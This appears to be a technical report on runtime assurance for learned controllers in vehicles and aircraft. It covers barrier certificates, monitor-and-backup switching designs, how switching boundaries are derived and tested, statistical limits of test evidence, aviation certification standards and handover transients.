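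A *barrier certificate* avoids following sets of states at all. It is a function h(x) that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive everywhere else. Under the backup's control, it must also satisfy

(∇h)ᵀ f(x, u) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, so the first term is the rate at which h changes. The function σ is increasing and equals zero at zero. The condition limits how fast h can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, so a system that starts with h above zero never reaches an unsafe state. Every state with a positive h is therefore recoverable.

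Damare and colleagues turn this into a switching test that needs little computation. The monitor uses a Taylor expansion to estimate h one control period ahead, then subtracts the estimate's largest possible error. It switches to the backup if the result is zero or less, or if the state might leave the range in which the error bound holds.

They tried the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, with a conventional controller as the backup. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 V. To test the switch, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the backup after 127.4 control periods, and the voltage would have broken the limit after 130.2.

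At 3.2 ms per period, that leaves about 9 ms. In the test, the boundary wasted little of the learned function's range, but the method depended heavily on the backup taking over immediately. A backup that needed 10 ms to act would usually have been too late, unless the designers had included the delay in the rule.

Finding h is the difficult part. The team's main method works only for systems whose equations are polynomials or can be rewritten as polynomials. The team also implemented a method that trains a small neural network to serve as h, but a solver must then prove that the network meets the conditions.

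### A simple threshold for a linear backup

Some designs replace the region with a limit on one measurement. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit with a controller that learns by trial and error, or reinforcement learning, to balance systems such as an upright pendulum. The backup is a linear controller, which multiplies the pendulum's angle and speed by fixed numbers to get the motor torque.

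A linear backup behaves as calculated only while the motor can deliver the torque the backup commands. This motor can deliver at most 2 Nm, and the backup commands 10.92 Nm per radian of tilt, so the tilt alone requires the motor's full torque at 2 ÷ 10.92 = 0.183 radians, or 10.5°. The team therefore set the threshold lower, at 8.6°. If the monitor predicts that the learned function's next action will take the pendulum past 8.6°, the backup takes over while the motor can still deliver more torque than the tilt requires.

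Outward speed reduces this margin, because the backup also applies 2.88 Nm for each radian per second. At 8.6°, the angle alone requires 1.64 Nm, so the motor reaches its 2 Nm limit if the pendulum is also falling outwards at more than about 7° per second. The pendulum may still recover, since 2 Nm is enough to hold it still at up to about 24°, but the proof no longer applies. A boundary that combined angle and speed would avoid this problem.

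The study's most complex system, a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, shows that spare torque alone doesn't guarantee recovery. The threshold was 10.1°, again below the angle at which the backup would reach its torque limit, which was 12.6°. But the backup updates its command only every 0.04 s, and the linear model predicts that deviations can grow by about 19 per cent with each update at that rate, so the proof of recovery fails. The learned controller never triggered the backup in the main tests, so they provide no evidence that the backup could have saved the drone.

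### Checking the backup's path at runtime

The monitor can check one path at a time instead of storing a region. At each update, it uses a model to predict the path the system would follow if the backup took over, and checks that this path stays in C and ends in S₀. This suits systems with too many variables for a stored region, because the monitor can ignore states that the system isn't near. However, each prediction has to finish before the next update, and it is only as accurate as the model.

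Kim and colleagues compare three methods of this kind. *Backup control barrier functions*, or backup CBFs, use the smallest safety margin on the backup's predicted path as a barrier function. An optimiser then finds the command that keeps the system recoverable and is closest to the main controller's command. The method adjusts the main controller's command instead of switching, so the backup never takes control.

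*Model predictive shielding* switches between a main controller and a backup. It predicts the path that would result if the main controller continued for one more update and the backup then took over. If that path is safe, the main controller continues. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

The third method, *gatekeeper*, checks many such paths, each with a later handover than the last, up to a fixed horizon. The main controller keeps control as long as at least one path is safe. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, since a handover after one update is among the options it checks.

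They tested all three methods in simulation. In the first scenario, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup drove the robot into a pocket at the side. In the second, a car followed a clear lane at 10 m/s. Its backup moved it across a lane with a moving obstacle to an empty lane on the other side. The figures are averages over five runs.

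| | Backup CBF | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: time with the main controller unchanged | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: robot reached its goal | No | No | Yes |
| Hallway: computing time per update | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms (1.30 ms in parallel) |
| Highway: time with the main controller unchanged | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: car reached its goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
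| Highway: computing time per update | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms (2.97 ms in parallel) |

With the first two methods, the robot went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the end of the hallway. With gatekeeper, it hid once and then left as soon as a later handover was safe. On the highway, the first two methods triggered unnecessary lane changes.

Five simulated runs per scenario are not much evidence, and Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped invent gatekeeper. The review does state that gatekeeper does little better than model predictive shielding if the horizon is too short or the handover times are too far apart, and that all three methods perform worse with a poor backup or an inaccurate model.

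A more serious problem arises when the main controller is a learned function. The extra states that gatekeeper accepts are those where a handover at the next update would be unsafe, so the system stays safe only if the main controller behaves as the monitor predicted until the later handover. The main controllers in these experiments were conventional ones that the monitor could simulate. A network that reacts to new camera images is much harder to predict, and if glare blinds the camera before the handover, there may be no safe backup.

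The car halfway past a parked van has the same problem. A handover might be safe only once the car is back in its own lane, so gatekeeper could let the learned model finish the manoeuvre. That is right only if the learned model can be relied on to finish it. Designers could reduce the risk of it failing partway by having it supply its whole plan beforehand and letting a trusted controller follow the plan.

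### The cost of a weak backup

The main objection to setting the boundary this way is that a weak backup leaves much of the learned function's ability unused. In the braking example, the learned function could stop within 30 m from 21.1 m/s, but the switching rule allows it only 14.3 m/s at that distance. Berrueta and colleagues similarly object that conventional safety methods restrict robots and racing cars near their physical limits, where they perform best.

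One option is to build a better backup. If the backup in the braking example could brake at 8 m/s² instead of 5, the boundary would move from 53.2 m to 36.3 m. Halving the takeover delay to 0.15 s instead would move it only to 48.2 m. But a more capable backup is usually harder to verify.

Berrueta and colleagues take this approach further with a backup that steers the vehicle back to a moving reference path. They calculate a tube around the path and prove that, after a handover at time τ anywhere inside the tube, the distance d from the path shrinks at a guaranteed rate γ:

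d(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ)) d(τ)

The distance combines position, speed and the other state variables. If γ is 1 per second, no more than 5 per cent of the distance remains after three seconds. The team needs an accurate model of the backup's behaviour but not of the learned function's. They report that the method repeatedly recovered a full-size IndyNXT racing car from an aggressive line at the limits of its grip in the rain, so a backup can evidently be much more capable than an emergency stop.

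Another approach is to use several backups that can recover from different states. Jäger and colleagues gave their delivery robot two versions of a conventional path-following controller. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The main controller may continue as long as at least one of them could return the robot to the path without letting it stray more than 1 m away.

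The team simulated 1,000 runs of each design, using a conventional controller with a deliberate steering fault in place of a learned function. With only the faster backup, the robot was on average 0.392 m from the path at the handover. With both backups, it was 0.439 m away, so the main controller could stray about 12 per cent farther, which is a modest gain.

Designers can also calculate different regions for different conditions. A single region has to allow for the worst conditions, even when the system is far from them. Jäger and colleagues divided the possible bends in the robot's path into groups and calculated a region for each. While the robot drives, the monitor uses only the states that are recoverable in every bend the robot could meet during a recovery, so it can ignore sharp bends when the robot is on a gentle stretch.

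A car could do the same with road conditions. Suppose the backup can brake at 5 m/s² on a wet road and 7 m/s² on a dry one. If the system identifies the road as dry, the boundary moves from 53.2 m to 40.3 m. But if the road is actually wet, the car could hit the obstacle at up to about 11 m/s. Whatever identifies the conditions is now as important to safety as the monitor. Jäger and colleagues had trouble identifying bends. When they estimated the curve from a long stretch of path, they could miss a sharp turn, and when they used a short stretch, noise caused false alarms.

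Their tests on the real robot show that model errors can easily cancel out such gains. In the idealised simulation, looking one control period ahead (0.05 s) was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m. On the real robot, the same look-ahead failed with every choice of backup, and the robot strayed by as much as 11.4 m.

With a look-ahead of 10 periods, each backup kept the robot within the 1 m limit when used alone. Making both available introduced a new failure, in which the system switched directly to the faster backup and the robot broke the limit. This happened in 3 of 43 interventions. Only a look-ahead of 15 periods, or 0.75 s, kept the robot within the limit in every configuration.

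The longer look-ahead makes up for effects that the model left out, such as wheel slip and slow actuators. The team found it by trial and error, so the mathematical proof no longer covers the system as built. They suggest including these effects in the original calculation. They also tested the design with a real learned function, a network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track with a look-ahead of 12 periods, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, excluding the start and end of each run. There was about one short intervention per run.

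### When nobody has verified the backup

Some of the most capable backups are too complex to verify, including neural networks and controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, proposes *Black-Box Simplex* as a way to use them. It checks each of the backup's plans while the system is running, so nobody has to prove beforehand that they will always be safe.

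At each step, the learned function proposes a command. The backup uses it as the first command in a sequence that should end in a state where the system is easy to keep safe. The decision module then checks the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the learned function's command. If it isn't, the module continues with the sequence it last stored until the backup produces another safe one.

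Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and is 60 m from the obstacle. The backup outputs a sequence that holds the speed for 0.1 s and then brakes at 5 m/s². This would stop the vehicle in 42 m, so the module stores the sequence. In the next step, a fault makes the backup output a sequence that brakes at only 1 m/s², which would take more than 200 m. The module rejects that sequence and starts braking at 5 m/s², as stored. The vehicle stops before the obstacle, even if the learned function is faulty too.

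Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated groups of robots and F-16 aircraft. In one test, 15 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle and had to stay 1,500 feet apart. The backup was based on the neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which the team considers unsafe, but the aircraft still kept the required distance. A learned function can serve as the backup as long as something else checks its plans.

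This approach moves the job of proving safety to the decision module, which needs an accurate model of the system and has to check each sequence quickly enough. If wind or other disturbances affect the outcome, the module must check every path that the system might follow, which brings back the computational load of reachability calculations at runtime. The system also needs a state that is easy to keep safe. A car can pull over and stop, but an aeroplane needs a different safe state because it can't stop in the air.

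A poor backup no longer makes the system unsafe, but it makes the system less useful, because the system takes control from the learned function whenever the backup fails to find a safe sequence. The switching boundary depends on what the backup proposes at each step, so engineers can't draw it on a chart for a reviewer to inspect. They have to estimate from simulations how often and where the system will switch.

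## Specifying the boundary while the learned function is being developed

The recoverable region covers only one reason to switch. Designers also want to switch when the learned function is in conditions it handles badly. Nobody can calculate those conditions in advance, so the machine-learning team finds them through testing.

### Why the machine-learning team draws the line

If a conventional braking program has to work up to 25 m/s, the requirement specifies that speed, the code implements it, and a reviewer can trace one to the other. With a complex trained network, people can't directly understand the design or trace its details back to the functions the system needs. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee drafting the planned aviation standard for machine learning, lists both problems among the gaps in current certification.

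Nobody can tell from a network's parameters that it misjudges distances in low sun. Someone has to run it on images taken in low sun and compare its answers with the true distances. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, suggests an approach that includes this step. Developers study the cases where the error is unusually high, work out which regions of the operating domain they come from, and propose limitations or changes to the architecture.

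The team also has a practical reason to keep control of the boundary. Retraining can fix one weakness and introduce another, so each new version of the network may need a new boundary, and the people who train it find out first. This arrangement is sensible, but it causes problems when the team passes on the boundary as a number without recording how uncertain it is, and that number becomes a requirement on the monitor.

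### Fitting a boundary to data

The simplest boundary is a set of limits on the inputs. The team finds the range of each input in the training data, perhaps cuts off the extremes, and has the monitor reject anything outside. If there are ten inputs that vary independently, and the team keeps the middle 99 per cent of each, the monitor will raise an alarm in about 10 per cent of ordinary situations. Separate ranges also miss combinations that are absent from the training data. The data may include plenty of low sun and plenty of wet road but no low sun on a wet road, and a monitor that checks each range separately will accept that combination.

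A description of the operating domain is broader. It might specify daylight, a dry or damp road, no snow and speeds up to 20 m/s. To fit the description to data, the team sorts its test results by condition and excludes the conditions with too many errors. As the team adds conditions, it has fewer tests for each combination. Five conditions with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, so 3,000 tests provide only about three for each.

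Developers have little help in writing these descriptions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2025 preprint, notes that defining the operating domain is central to EASA's approach but that EASA gives developers no further guidance on it. A list of conditions can always omit one that nobody thought of, and Fenn and colleagues say that assuming the domain can be defined completely can be problematic when the network's job is perception, which means turning sensor data into a description of the surroundings.

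Another option is to set a threshold on the confidence score that many networks produce with each answer. The team runs the network on labelled examples and picks a threshold that lets through few enough wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. Fenn and colleagues examine designs of this kind by Groß and colleagues for road vehicles. In these designs, if an estimate, such as the friction between tyre and road, is too uncertain, the system replaces it with a worst-case value. This works only if the uncertainty figure is reliable, and a network can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, especially on inputs unlike its training data.

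Some of these designs also relax the threshold when the situation seems to carry little risk. Fenn and colleagues doubt that aviation would accept this, particularly for functions with a high assurance level. The regulations require margins for unforeseen conditions, and small reductions across many aviation systems can add up over the years to a risk that nobody approved.

With a threshold on unfamiliarity, a detector measures how far a new input lies from the training data, and the monitor switches when the distance exceeds the threshold. The team may have to set this threshold using familiar data alone, because it has few unfamiliar examples. It might choose the value at which 99 per cent of familiar images pass. That fixes the rate of false alarms, but the team still won't know what share of unfamiliar images the detector will catch.

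Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. If the monitor checks ten times a second and 1 per cent of checks give a false alarm, it will raise one every ten seconds on average. The team will then want to loosen the threshold, which makes the detector miss more. It will also miss inputs that look familiar but that the network still gets wrong. Fenn and colleagues call these surprises, and point out that a monitor for them is hard to specify because nobody knows about them beforehand.

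### A level A monitor with a level C number

For conventional software, current practice allows a split in assurance levels. If a failure could be catastrophic, the monitor and the backup take level A, and the complex function may then drop to level C. Fenn and colleagues give three conditions for using the same split around a learned function:

- The learned function must itself reach at least level C, and designers may use the reduction only once. If they have already lowered the level because another system on the aircraft would catch the error, they can't lower it again here.
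- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

Keeping the parts separate could in principle make the monitor independent. Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether the other two conditions can be met for a learned function.

The split matters more because EASA, under Issue 02, will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents contain no items at level A or B. A constituent is the model together with the software and hardware that run it. EASA also allows no reduction of level inside a constituent, so designers can't put two networks in one constituent, have them check each other, and lower the level of each. A learned function can therefore take part in a job where failure could be catastrophic only if conventional parts around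 it are assigned the higher level.

The same limit applies to the monitor. According to Fenn and colleagues, many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned. If EASA treats such a detector as a machine-learning constituent, which seems hard to avoid, the detector can't be a level A monitor.

The braking example shows how a monitor that works correctly can enforce the wrong switching distance. The machine-learning team knows that its function stops the vehicle in 27 m from 20 m/s. It adds 3 m for safety and reports that the function can stop the vehicle in time until the obstacle is 30 m away. The system engineers therefore require the monitor to switch to the backup at 30 m if the vehicle is still travelling at 20 m/s.

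Following the level A process, engineers then trace the requirement to the code and test the monitor on both sides of 30 m, and people who didn't write the code review it. The finished monitor switches at 30 m every time. But the backup needs 46 m, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 13.4 m/s if it crosses the 30 m line just after one of the monitor's checks.

The 27 m figure is wrong because it describes what the learned function can do, while the outcome of a handover depends on what the backup can do. Better testing by the machine-learning team wouldn't have corrected it, since measuring the stopping distance with level A rigour would still have given 27 m. The correct figure from the earlier calculation, 53.2 m, uses none of the team's test results.

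Lack of rigour matters more for a boundary that has to come from the network's tests, such as a limit on glare. How much it matters depends on what else the monitor can measure. If a trusted radar measures the distance to the obstacle, the monitor will switch at 53.2 m even if the glare limit is useless. If only the network detects obstacles, the monitor has no distance to check, and the glare limit may be the only protection. A perception function therefore depends on the level C number far more than a control function does.

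A strict reviewer might reply that following the process would prevent all of this, because someone has to confirm that the requirements of a level A part are right as well as correctly implemented. Brat and Pai (2023) recommend such a check in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a report for NASA. They say that the monitor's specification needs to be assured correct to a level that matches how critical the monitor is, and that it must come from system-level requirements and assumptions that domain experts have validated.

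This is the right principle, and following it would have exposed the error in the 30 m figure, which anyone who knew the backup's stopping distance could have seen. It is much harder to apply to glare. To confirm a brightness limit, an expert needs data on how the network behaves in bright light. The only such data may be the set that the machine-learning team used to choose the limit, and an expert's approval doesn't make those data any better.

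The monitor's inputs can also cause the mismatch. A network's software usually prepares its data first, for example by checking ranges or filling in missing values, and a monitor needs some of the same steps. Fenn and colleagues warn against putting the monitor inside the learned function to reuse those steps. Either the monitor would then have the learned function's lower assurance level, or the rest of the function would have to meet the monitor's higher one. The preparation may also remove what the monitor needs to detect. If it evens out the brightness of each image, a monitor that receives the prepared image can't detect the glare.

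### What test data can support

Suppose a team runs n independent tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate p that the team can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the one at which a clean result would have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Independent tests, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
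| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A team that runs 3,000 tests without a failure might report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if only 200 of those tests were near the boundary, they support only an upper bound of 1.5 per cent there. A network that fails in 1 per cent of situations near the boundary would pass all 200 tests about 13 per cent of the time. A single failure in the 200 would raise the bound to about 2.3 per cent. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000 near the boundary, the team would need about 3,000 tests there without a failure.

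These figures are far from the aviation target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If every failure near the boundary would be catastrophic, a bound of 1 in 1,000 is enough only if the aircraft meets such situations no more than once in a million flight hours. With a bound of 1.5 per cent, the limit is once in 15 million hours. Test data can't show that the aircraft meets the target without some other argument, such as evidence that these situations are extremely rare or that another part of the aircraft would prevent the accident.

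The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are video frames from 30 drives. Frames from one drive share the same road, weather and sun, so the network may well handle all of them or none. In the worst case, the 3,000 frames count as only 30 tests, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 9.5 per cent. The tests must also resemble the conditions the vehicle will meet, so summer drives are poor evidence of how the network handles low winter sun.

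EASA suggests another way to estimate a failure rate from test results. Developers measure the error on the development data, estimate the *generalisation gap*, which is how much worse the network is likely to do on new data, and combine the two. If the measured error is 0.4 per cent and the gap is 0.3 points, they should plan for 0.7 per cent and set their performance margins accordingly.

EASA warns that the result is an average. An overall error of 0.7 per cent could mean 7 per cent in the tenth of situations nearest the boundary and none elsewhere, which is the worst distribution for a switching decision. EASA also acknowledges that relating machine learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs further study.

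All of these calculations assume that the team fixed the boundary before it looked at the test results. In practice, a team may try several detectors with several settings and keep the combination that works best. Suppose it tries 20 candidate boundaries on the same 200 tests, and each lets through a failure 2 per cent of the time. Any one candidate has a 1.8 per cent chance of letting no failures through in the 200 tests. But if the candidates' failures are unrelated, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will let none through, and the team will choose that one.

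A simple correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all the candidates, leaving 0.25 per cent for each. The bound for 200 clean tests then rises from 1.5 to about 3 per cent. The correction only works if the team counted every candidate it tried.

Moving a single threshold until the last failure disappears does less damage. If the team committed to that rule beforehand, the 3/n bound still holds for the share of all situations in which the monitor accepts a wrong answer. The bound doesn't cover the failure rate among accepted situations, which could be twice as high if the monitor accepts only half of all situations.

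The usual protection is to set aside some data that nobody looks at until the boundary is final. If the boundary fails on these data and the team adjusts it, the data have become part of the tuning, and the next check needs a new set. A team can easily run out of suitable data near the boundary, where they are scarce and may be dangerous to collect.

### The remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is to derive the boundary again with the rigour that the monitor's level requires. Designers should always do this for the limit on what the backup can recover from. It takes some analysis and track time, and in the braking example it moves the boundary from 30 m to 53.2 m.

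For a limit that depends on the network, such as glare, the same remedy may not be feasible. Someone would have to collect and label the data, run the tests and analyse the results to level A. EASA says it restricts machine learning partly because there are no accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

Designers can instead treat the machine-learning team's figure as a proposal and have other people try to disprove it with their own data. This exposes large errors quickly. The first simulated handover at 30 m would end in a collision, and the proposal would be rejected within a day. Small errors take much more testing to find. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 near the boundary, independent verifiers need the same 3,000 tests without a failure as anyone else. The ACAS Xu study could use formal proofs to locate the network's errors, but only because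 it had a trusted table to compare against.

Engineers could add a margin instead, which looks easier, but they need a reason for its size. The backup needs 46 m even with a perfectly timed switch, so adding 10 per cent to the 30 m figure is not enough, and adding 50 per cent still leaves it a metre short. A justified margin is the sum of identified errors, such as 1 m for the distance sensor, 2 m for the interval between checks and an allowance for the generalisation gap. Each addition makes the monitor switch earlier and more often, which is a disadvantage when the backup is weaker than the learned function.

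Fenn and colleagues discuss a margin for road vehicles that is backed by a mathematical proof. A network draws a box around each object it detects, but the box may cut off part of the object. Schuster and colleagues enlarge every box just enough to guarantee that it contains the whole object. The guarantee holds only if a box in service overlaps the true box at least as much as the worst box in training did. The margin does not help with objects that the network misses altogether, because they have no box to enlarge.

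Restricting the operation can make a doubtful boundary harmless. If a trusted speed limiter is set to 14.3 m/s, the backup can stop within 30 m even after the monitoring delay, so the team's figure becomes safe. This lowers the top speed by 28 per cent and makes journeys at top speed take 40 per cent longer, which is a good trade-off for a delivery robot but a bad one for a motorway lorry. The system must also be able to enforce the restriction. A speed limiter is simple, but a rule against driving in low sun requires something that recognises low sun, and this may be the same problem the restriction was meant to avoid.

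The last option is to claim less credit for the monitor. If the evidence for its boundary is only level C quality, the designers can count the monitor only as level C, however well they built its software. They then can't justify using the system where its failure could be catastrophic. They may have to use it for a less critical job or find another independent protection that supplies the missing assurance. For a vehicle that might hit something at 45 km/h, this probably means keeping an attentive driver, which might defeat the purpose of the project.

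A design will usually need more than one of these remedies. The limit on what the backup can recover from is worth deriving in full, because it is the most important number in the system and conventional methods can produce it. A boundary that depends on the network's weaknesses is better treated as provisional, with operation restricted wherever there are too few independent tests.

### Does runtime assurance excuse the learned function?

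The two main American documents on the subject disagree about how much to require of the learned function. Requiring much of it seems wasteful if the monitor and the backup keep the system safe whatever it does.

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is written mainly for unmanned aircraft. It defines a complex function as one that hasn't gone through accepted design assurance. Runtime assurance can replace or supplement that process. A designer could therefore use a car manufacturer's component, or software whose source code nobody can inspect, as long as assured parts surround it. Those parts are the monitor, the switch, the backup and the *input manager*, which checks the data the others use.

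Brat and Pai compared their recommendations with the ASTM standard and found that the two mostly agree, but they differ on the learned function's own assurance obligations. In Brat and Pai's view, runtime assurance doesn't remove or replace any of these. Safety is a property of the whole system, and careful development of the learned function adds a layer of defence against harmful interactions that only appear when the parts work together.

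Brat and Pai also argue that the ASTM standard is closer to their position than it first appears, because it advises designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for poor design of the complex function. Judging whether a design is poor requires objectives to measure it against, and they would use the ordinary assurance objectives. The argument is reasonable, but it goes further than the standard, which gives this advice as a best practice, using "should", and reserves "shall" for requirements.

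A simple calculation supports NASA's position. Suppose the monitor and backup together fail once in every 100,000 times they are needed. If the learned function needs them once in 10,000 flight hours, the system fails about once in a billion hours. If it needs them once in ten hours, the system fails about once in a million hours, even with the same monitor and backup. A badly developed learned function can therefore offset some of the safety that the other parts provide.

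The ASTM position is easier to defend once it is clear where the boundary in that standard comes from. The designer first defines the limits within which the aircraft is safe and then derives the monitor's trigger threshold from those limits, allowing for every delay from the sensor to the completed recovery. The standard also defines the region in which the system may operate:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

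D_RF is the set of states for which engineers can show at design time that a backup will keep the aircraft safe or restore the lost function. D_M is the set for which they can show that a monitor will detect misbehaviour. The designer must ensure that the system operates only where the two sets overlap. In the braking example, a threshold of 30 m would break this rule, because the vehicle would already be outside D_RF.

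A boundary derived in this way depends on the aircraft's limits and the backup's abilities, not on the learned function's test results, so a new version of the network doesn't change it. This is why ASTM International can tell designers that they may be able to upgrade the learned function after certification with little change to the approval.

The exemption makes much less sense when the boundary comes from the network's weaknesses. The monitor then relies on the team's tests, which makes them safety evidence, and an unassured process would be producing a requirement for an assured part. Retraining the network could also change its weaknesses, leaving the monitor with a boundary based on the old ones. There is also no known way to calculate D_M for a detector of unfamiliar images, because that would require establishing in advance which images it will recognise as unfamiliar.

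So the ASTM approach can work for a learned controller when the monitor has trusted measurements of everything that matters, such as altitude and distance from terrain. NASA's approach is safer for learned perception, because there the monitor can't be specified without some of the assurance work on the network.

The documents also place different emphasis on false alarms. ASTM International advises designers to set the threshold so that the false alarm rate is acceptable, and to record that rate in the specification. Brat and Pai suggest that more false alarms may be tolerable when the monitor is more critical. That is reasonable only where a false alarm does little harm, which isn't the case in the braking example.

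### Where the rules stood in October 2026

None of the main European documents on machine learning in aviation was final. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It covers systems that assist a person or work with one. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA said in Issue 02 that it would revisit its exclusion of levels A and B as experience grew, so designers who depend on that limit should check it against the final text of Issue 03.

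EASA is also preparing formal rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026), the comment period closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

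The planned standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers how to develop the learned function itself. SAE International and EUROCAE described its seventh draft in August 2025. By then, a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The first issue would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it would not apply above level C. A second issue would cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

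That draft treats the machine-learning constituent as the point where conventional system development gives way to a process designed for learned models. The system engineers pass requirements to the machine-learning team there. If the team discovers a boundary in testing, it has to pass that boundary back, from a process that goes no higher than level C into the specification of a monitor that may need level A. A reviewer should look closely at who received the boundary value and what they did to check it.

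The committee was aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's list of working-group documents gives the end of 2026 as the new target. Supporting information is due in mid-2027.

ARP4754B, the current version of the aircraft development guidelines, is already in use. EASA names it in Issue 02 as a standard that applicants may adapt when they allocate assurance levels, down to the machine-learning constituent as a whole. SAE International, which publishes the guidelines, has since added the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), a 42-page document on areas that may need more explanation before engineers can apply them. The notice contains recommendations and no regulatory requirements. SAE's catalogue listed a notice with the same title and scope as AIR4757 in June and as AIR1258 in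 July, so readers may find it under either number.

Until the new documents are final, EASA can apply its concept paper to a project through a certification review item, which sets out how EASA will handle a particular issue on that project. This lets designers agree early with EASA on who will establish the switching boundary, with what data and to what level.

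## Limiting abrupt changes in output

A handover can do harm even at the right moment if the output changes too suddenly. In the braking example, the vehicle may be holding 20 m/s when the backup takes over and brakes at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. The vehicle stops before the obstacle, but a standing passenger may fall, and a lorry following closely may hit the vehicle from behind. Engineers call a disturbance caused by the switch a *transient*.

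### How a switch disturbs the system

The simplest transient is a step in the command, equal in size to the difference between the two functions' outputs at the moment of the switch. Some designs guarantee a step. The shield in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) replaces a neural network's command with a linear controller's whenever the two differ by more than a threshold λ, so each intervention changes the command by more than λ. A lower threshold permits smaller steps but triggers more of them, and it gives control more often to the linear controllers, which are typically worse than the network at keeping the system stable. The researchers search automatically for a compromise.

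A mismatch between the backup's memory and current conditions can disturb the system for several seconds after the switch. For example, the learned function might be holding the steering 3° to the left against a steady crosswind. Many conventional controllers counter a steady push with an *integrator*, which keeps a running total of past errors. If the backup's integrator starts at zero, the vehicle drifts downwind until the total is large enough to counter the wind.

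A reversal of discrete advice is harder to handle. An aircraft that is already turning has to roll through level flight before it can turn the other way, and for a moment it isn't turning to avoid the intruder in either direction.

Timing can also cause a transient. If the backup's first output arrives late, the actuators hold the old command and then jump to catch up. When the command is an increment, a repeated output is applied twice. For example, if the learned function and the backup both respond to one request to turn the wheel 2° further left, the wheel turns 4°.

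| Disturbance | Actuators | Structure | Occupants | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in the command | May reach their speed or force limits | Sudden load | A jolt that may knock people over | Startled, and may correct too strongly |
| Mismatched memory | Work hard for several seconds to correct the drift | Loads build up and may reverse | Swaying or surging | Sees an error grow after an apparently clean handover |
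| Reversed advice | Travel from one side to the other | Load reverses while it is still high | Thrown one way and then the other | Gets contradictory instructions and may follow the old one |
| Gap or repeat | Freeze and then jump, or move twice | Small, unless the command was already large | A jerk | May miss an instruction or obey it twice |

According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, abrupt switching can wear out actuators and interrupt other on-board components. A large enough jump in output can also exceed what the hardware can do. *A Bumpless Transfer Method for Automatic Flight Control Switching* (Neamtu and Stoica, 2012) focuses mainly on the risk that a newly connected flight controller may command more than the aircraft's actuators can deliver. The aircraft then stops following the commands that engineers assumed in their stability analysis.

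### What aviation law allows

Section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations already limits transients for autopilots and related equipment. It covers *flight guidance systems* on transport aeroplanes, including the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director, which displays steering cues to the pilot. The online eCFR text, *Flight guidance system*, defines a transient as a disturbance in the control or flight path that isn't consistent with the crew's inputs or environmental conditions. It sets limits for different events.

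| Event | Conditions | Largest transient allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging or switching the system, a mode or a sensor | No distinction made | Minor |
| Disengaging an automatic control function | Normal | Minor |
| Disengaging an automatic control function | Rare normal or non-normal | Significant |

A *minor transient* wouldn't significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can handle it with actions well within their capabilities. It may slightly increase their workload or cause some physical discomfort to passengers or cabin crew.

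A *significant transient* may significantly reduce safety margins, increase the crew's workload, and cause discomfort to the crew and physical distress to passengers or cabin crew, possibly with non-fatal injuries. However, the pilots must be able to keep the aircraft within its normal flight envelope, or return it there, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Recovery must also not require control forces above a set limit, or accelerations or attitudes that might endanger the occupants further.

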